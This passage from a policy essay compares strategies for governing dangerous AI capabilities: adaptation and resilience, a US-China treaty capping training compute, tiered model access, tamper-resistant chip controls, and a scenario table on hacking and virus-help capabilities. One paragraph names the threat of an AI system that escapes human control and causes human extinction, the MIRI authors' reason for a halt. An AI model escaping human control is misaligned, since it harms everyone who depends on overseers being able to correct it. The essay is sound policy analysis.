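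Kapoor and Narayanan therefore agree with Toner about most measures, but she ties her proposals more closely to a particular capability and the time before it spreads. They would invest in general resilience whether or not anyone can predict the next danger. They warn that if a government relies on nonproliferation alone, one discovery that makes training much cheaper could overwhelm its controls, and the damage would be worse because nobody had prepared.

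The main weakness of this strategy is that governments may not carry it out. A president can restrict a company with one letter, as the US government did in June, but protecting thousands of hospitals takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the federal government isn't known for doing this well. Private money may help. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to societal resilience, according to ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, but the article's more than 50 contributing experts couldn't agree on what "resilience" covers. RAND (2026) defines it as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. That is a clear enough goal, but it doesn't give governments a way to measure whether their spending has made society more resilient.

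### Stopping before the dangerous model exists

Scher, Barnett and their co-authors at MIRI think adaptation will not be enough. They expect AI to enable some attacks, probably including ones with biological weapons, that are cheap to carry out and nearly impossible to defend against. Even where defenders could eventually win, attackers may have working tools first. They worry most about an AI system that no one can control and that causes human extinction. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify halting AI progress for decades if necessary.

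The proposed treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as those in self-driving cars.

The upper threshold is far below the frontier. Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute as the limit allows, and Scher and colleagues estimate that even DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b took four or five times as much. The threshold is so low partly because nobody knows how large a run would produce a dangerous model, and partly because a mistake would be very hard to correct, since inspectors would then have to watch every small cluster that could run the model.

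The treaty would also restrict research, because better algorithms could make a limit on compute useless. Scher and colleagues worry about both steady improvement and sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2. After another improvement that large, training a model as capable as the limit now allows would take under seven months instead of about four years on the 16 H100s that anyone could keep outside a monitored site. A method unlike today's might need even less hardware, and inspectors might get no warning.

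Scher and colleagues admit that under the treaty the world would lose the benefits of more advanced AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections could expose secrets. They also accept that governments could abuse their power to track researchers and data centres, but argue that whoever controlled a superintelligence would have far more dangerous powers. They say that no government is ready to sign such a treaty. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A halt by both countries without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years.

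Anyone who doubts that uncontrollable AI is a serious near-term possibility will find it hard to justify these costs just to prevent misuse. The treaty would do little about models that are already public, so a criminal with a copy of GLM-5.3 could keep using it.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues more modestly that governments that don't want to halt AI now may want to later, so they should avoid losing the ability to do it. He lists 15 ways they could lose it and rates how hard each would be to reverse. A state that refuses inspections can change its mind, but Barnett rates five developments as almost impossible to reverse, including better algorithms, new methods that need less compute, and the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model.

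Barnett recommends that governments keep the option open by finding out where existing chips are, requiring tamper-resistant location tracking on new ones, and keeping chip-making equipment out of countries unlikely to cooperate. They should also fund ways to tell training from ordinary use and require developers to report dangerous capabilities, and Washington and Beijing should begin exchanging information. These measures would cost far less than a halt, and many would also help curb smuggling.

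However, these measures would not stop algorithms from improving, so the option would lose value even if governments adopted all of them. Kapoor and Narayanan's question about where restrictions would end also applies to Barnett's argument. He says that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance and concludes that governments should act early, but the same reasoning could justify stricter measures at any time.

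### Access by tier, and control inside the chip

Some proposals would restrict models in proportion to the danger. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) describes three tiers. Models for learning would have deliberately limited abilities and open weights, and people could use them anonymously. Models for research and business would require registration and other checks that get stricter as ability rises, though weaker models might still be downloadable. Only vetted organisations could use the most capable models, through hosted access or a similar arrangement that records use and can be withdrawn.

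An independent body would score each model on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of errors or misuse in the field where people use it, and its purpose and safety record. The highest of the four scores would decide the model's tier. A model of average ability could therefore reach the top tier if it can acquire resources or create other agents without supervision, and a company couldn't lower a powerful model's tier by calling it educational.

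Toh and Jain describe the top tier as models at or near the frontier, but they also want tests of dangerous capabilities to decide most cases, which leaves the definition unclear. The two criteria select the same models only while a capability is new. Once models behind the frontier have it too, the authority has to choose between releasing them and restricting a rapidly growing number of models. The scheme also needs countries to cooperate. Toh and Jain expect some weights to leak and some developers to publish regardless, so they claim only that tiers would make the spread of frontier models rarer and more expensive.

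*The Open Weight Paradox* argues that restrictions can make AI harder to oversee, because people who lose legal access turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and private copies. Its author, Vinicius Santana Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools. This is weak evidence about the effects of a state restricting open weights, since the employees were breaking company rules to use public tools. The paper makes a stronger argument about fairness. Only 30 countries host public cloud regions with GPUs, so for many others a downloaded model is the most realistic way to have their own AI.

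*The Open Weight Paradox* would therefore leave models fairly open and put the controls in the hardware. A tamper-resistant processor beside each AI chip would check how its owner uses it. The processor could prove, for instance, that a training run stayed below a set number of operations without revealing anything else. Gomes proposes starting with three rules: chips would keep a signed record of large training runs, the most capable models would run only on approved hardware, and chips would regularly report that they were following the rules. A chip that failed to report would lose some of its abilities but would not shut down at once.

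Data centres already hold roughly 20 million AI chips, however, and most will keep working for years without such a processor. Anyone with an ordinary file of published weights can run it on one of them. Chips with the processor would gradually outnumber them, but only if Nvidia and a few other manufacturers agreed to the design or governments forced them to adopt it. Toner doubts that features of this kind can stop terrorists, but thinks they might one day help the United States and China check each other's compliance with an agreement about frontier AI. Such an agreement would cover large data centres full of new chips, where Gomes' rules would work best.

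### One capability, six months apart

Suppose that in January a closed American model becomes the first that can take over a typical hospital's network without human help, and that in July a Chinese company finishes an open-weight model that can do the same. The table shows what policymakers could do under each strategy.

| Strategy | January to July | After July |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Protect the American weights, vet users, seek a ban on publishing such models | If the ban holds, enforce it on more developers each year; if not, prosecute misuse |
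| Delay and adapt | Give defenders the model first and help hospitals with urgent repairs | Continue the repairs and look for the next capability |
| Prepare first | Speed up security work that began before January | Rely on that work, whichever model attackers use |
| Stop earlier | Prohibit the Chinese training run, if it is still going, and monitor the American model | Keep limits on chips and research for years |
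| Tiered access | Put both models in the top tier, so that neither may publish weights | Keep testing cheaper models for the same ability |
| Control in chips | Start adding controls to new chips | Gain influence slowly as old chips wear out |

Prevention and tiered access can change what happens in July only if the Chinese government acts. It might do so for its own reasons, since its draft export controls would ban exports of AI systems that are very good at hacking. But an American government could not count on that, and six months is very little time to negotiate a treaty. The cap on training would work best if it had been in force the year before, because then neither company could have legally trained its model. If governments adopted it only in January, they would have to deal with a dangerous model that already existed, which is the situation Scher and colleagues most want to avoid.

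The hospitals can do a fair amount by themselves. Companies take a median of 43 days to patch a critical flaw, so a hospital working at that pace could complete about four rounds of patching before July. It could also make offline backups, separate old equipment from the rest of the network and rehearse working without computers. It probably could not replace every scanner that no longer gets security updates. A hospital that started two years earlier would be in a much better position, and the work would be useful even if the Chinese model never appeared, because ordinary ransomware gangs also attack hospitals.

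Now suppose the capability is expert help with making a known virus, and the dates are the same. DNA suppliers could tighten their checks within six months, and governments could buy masks. They could not test and manufacture new vaccines in time, and a single successful attack might kill millions of people. Prevention is worth much more in this case, even if it only lasts a few years. So a government could reasonably rely on adaptation against most hacking and still push hard for a ban on publishing models with an expert virologist's skills. It would need to start work on the vaccines at the same time, because the ban would become harder to enforce every year.
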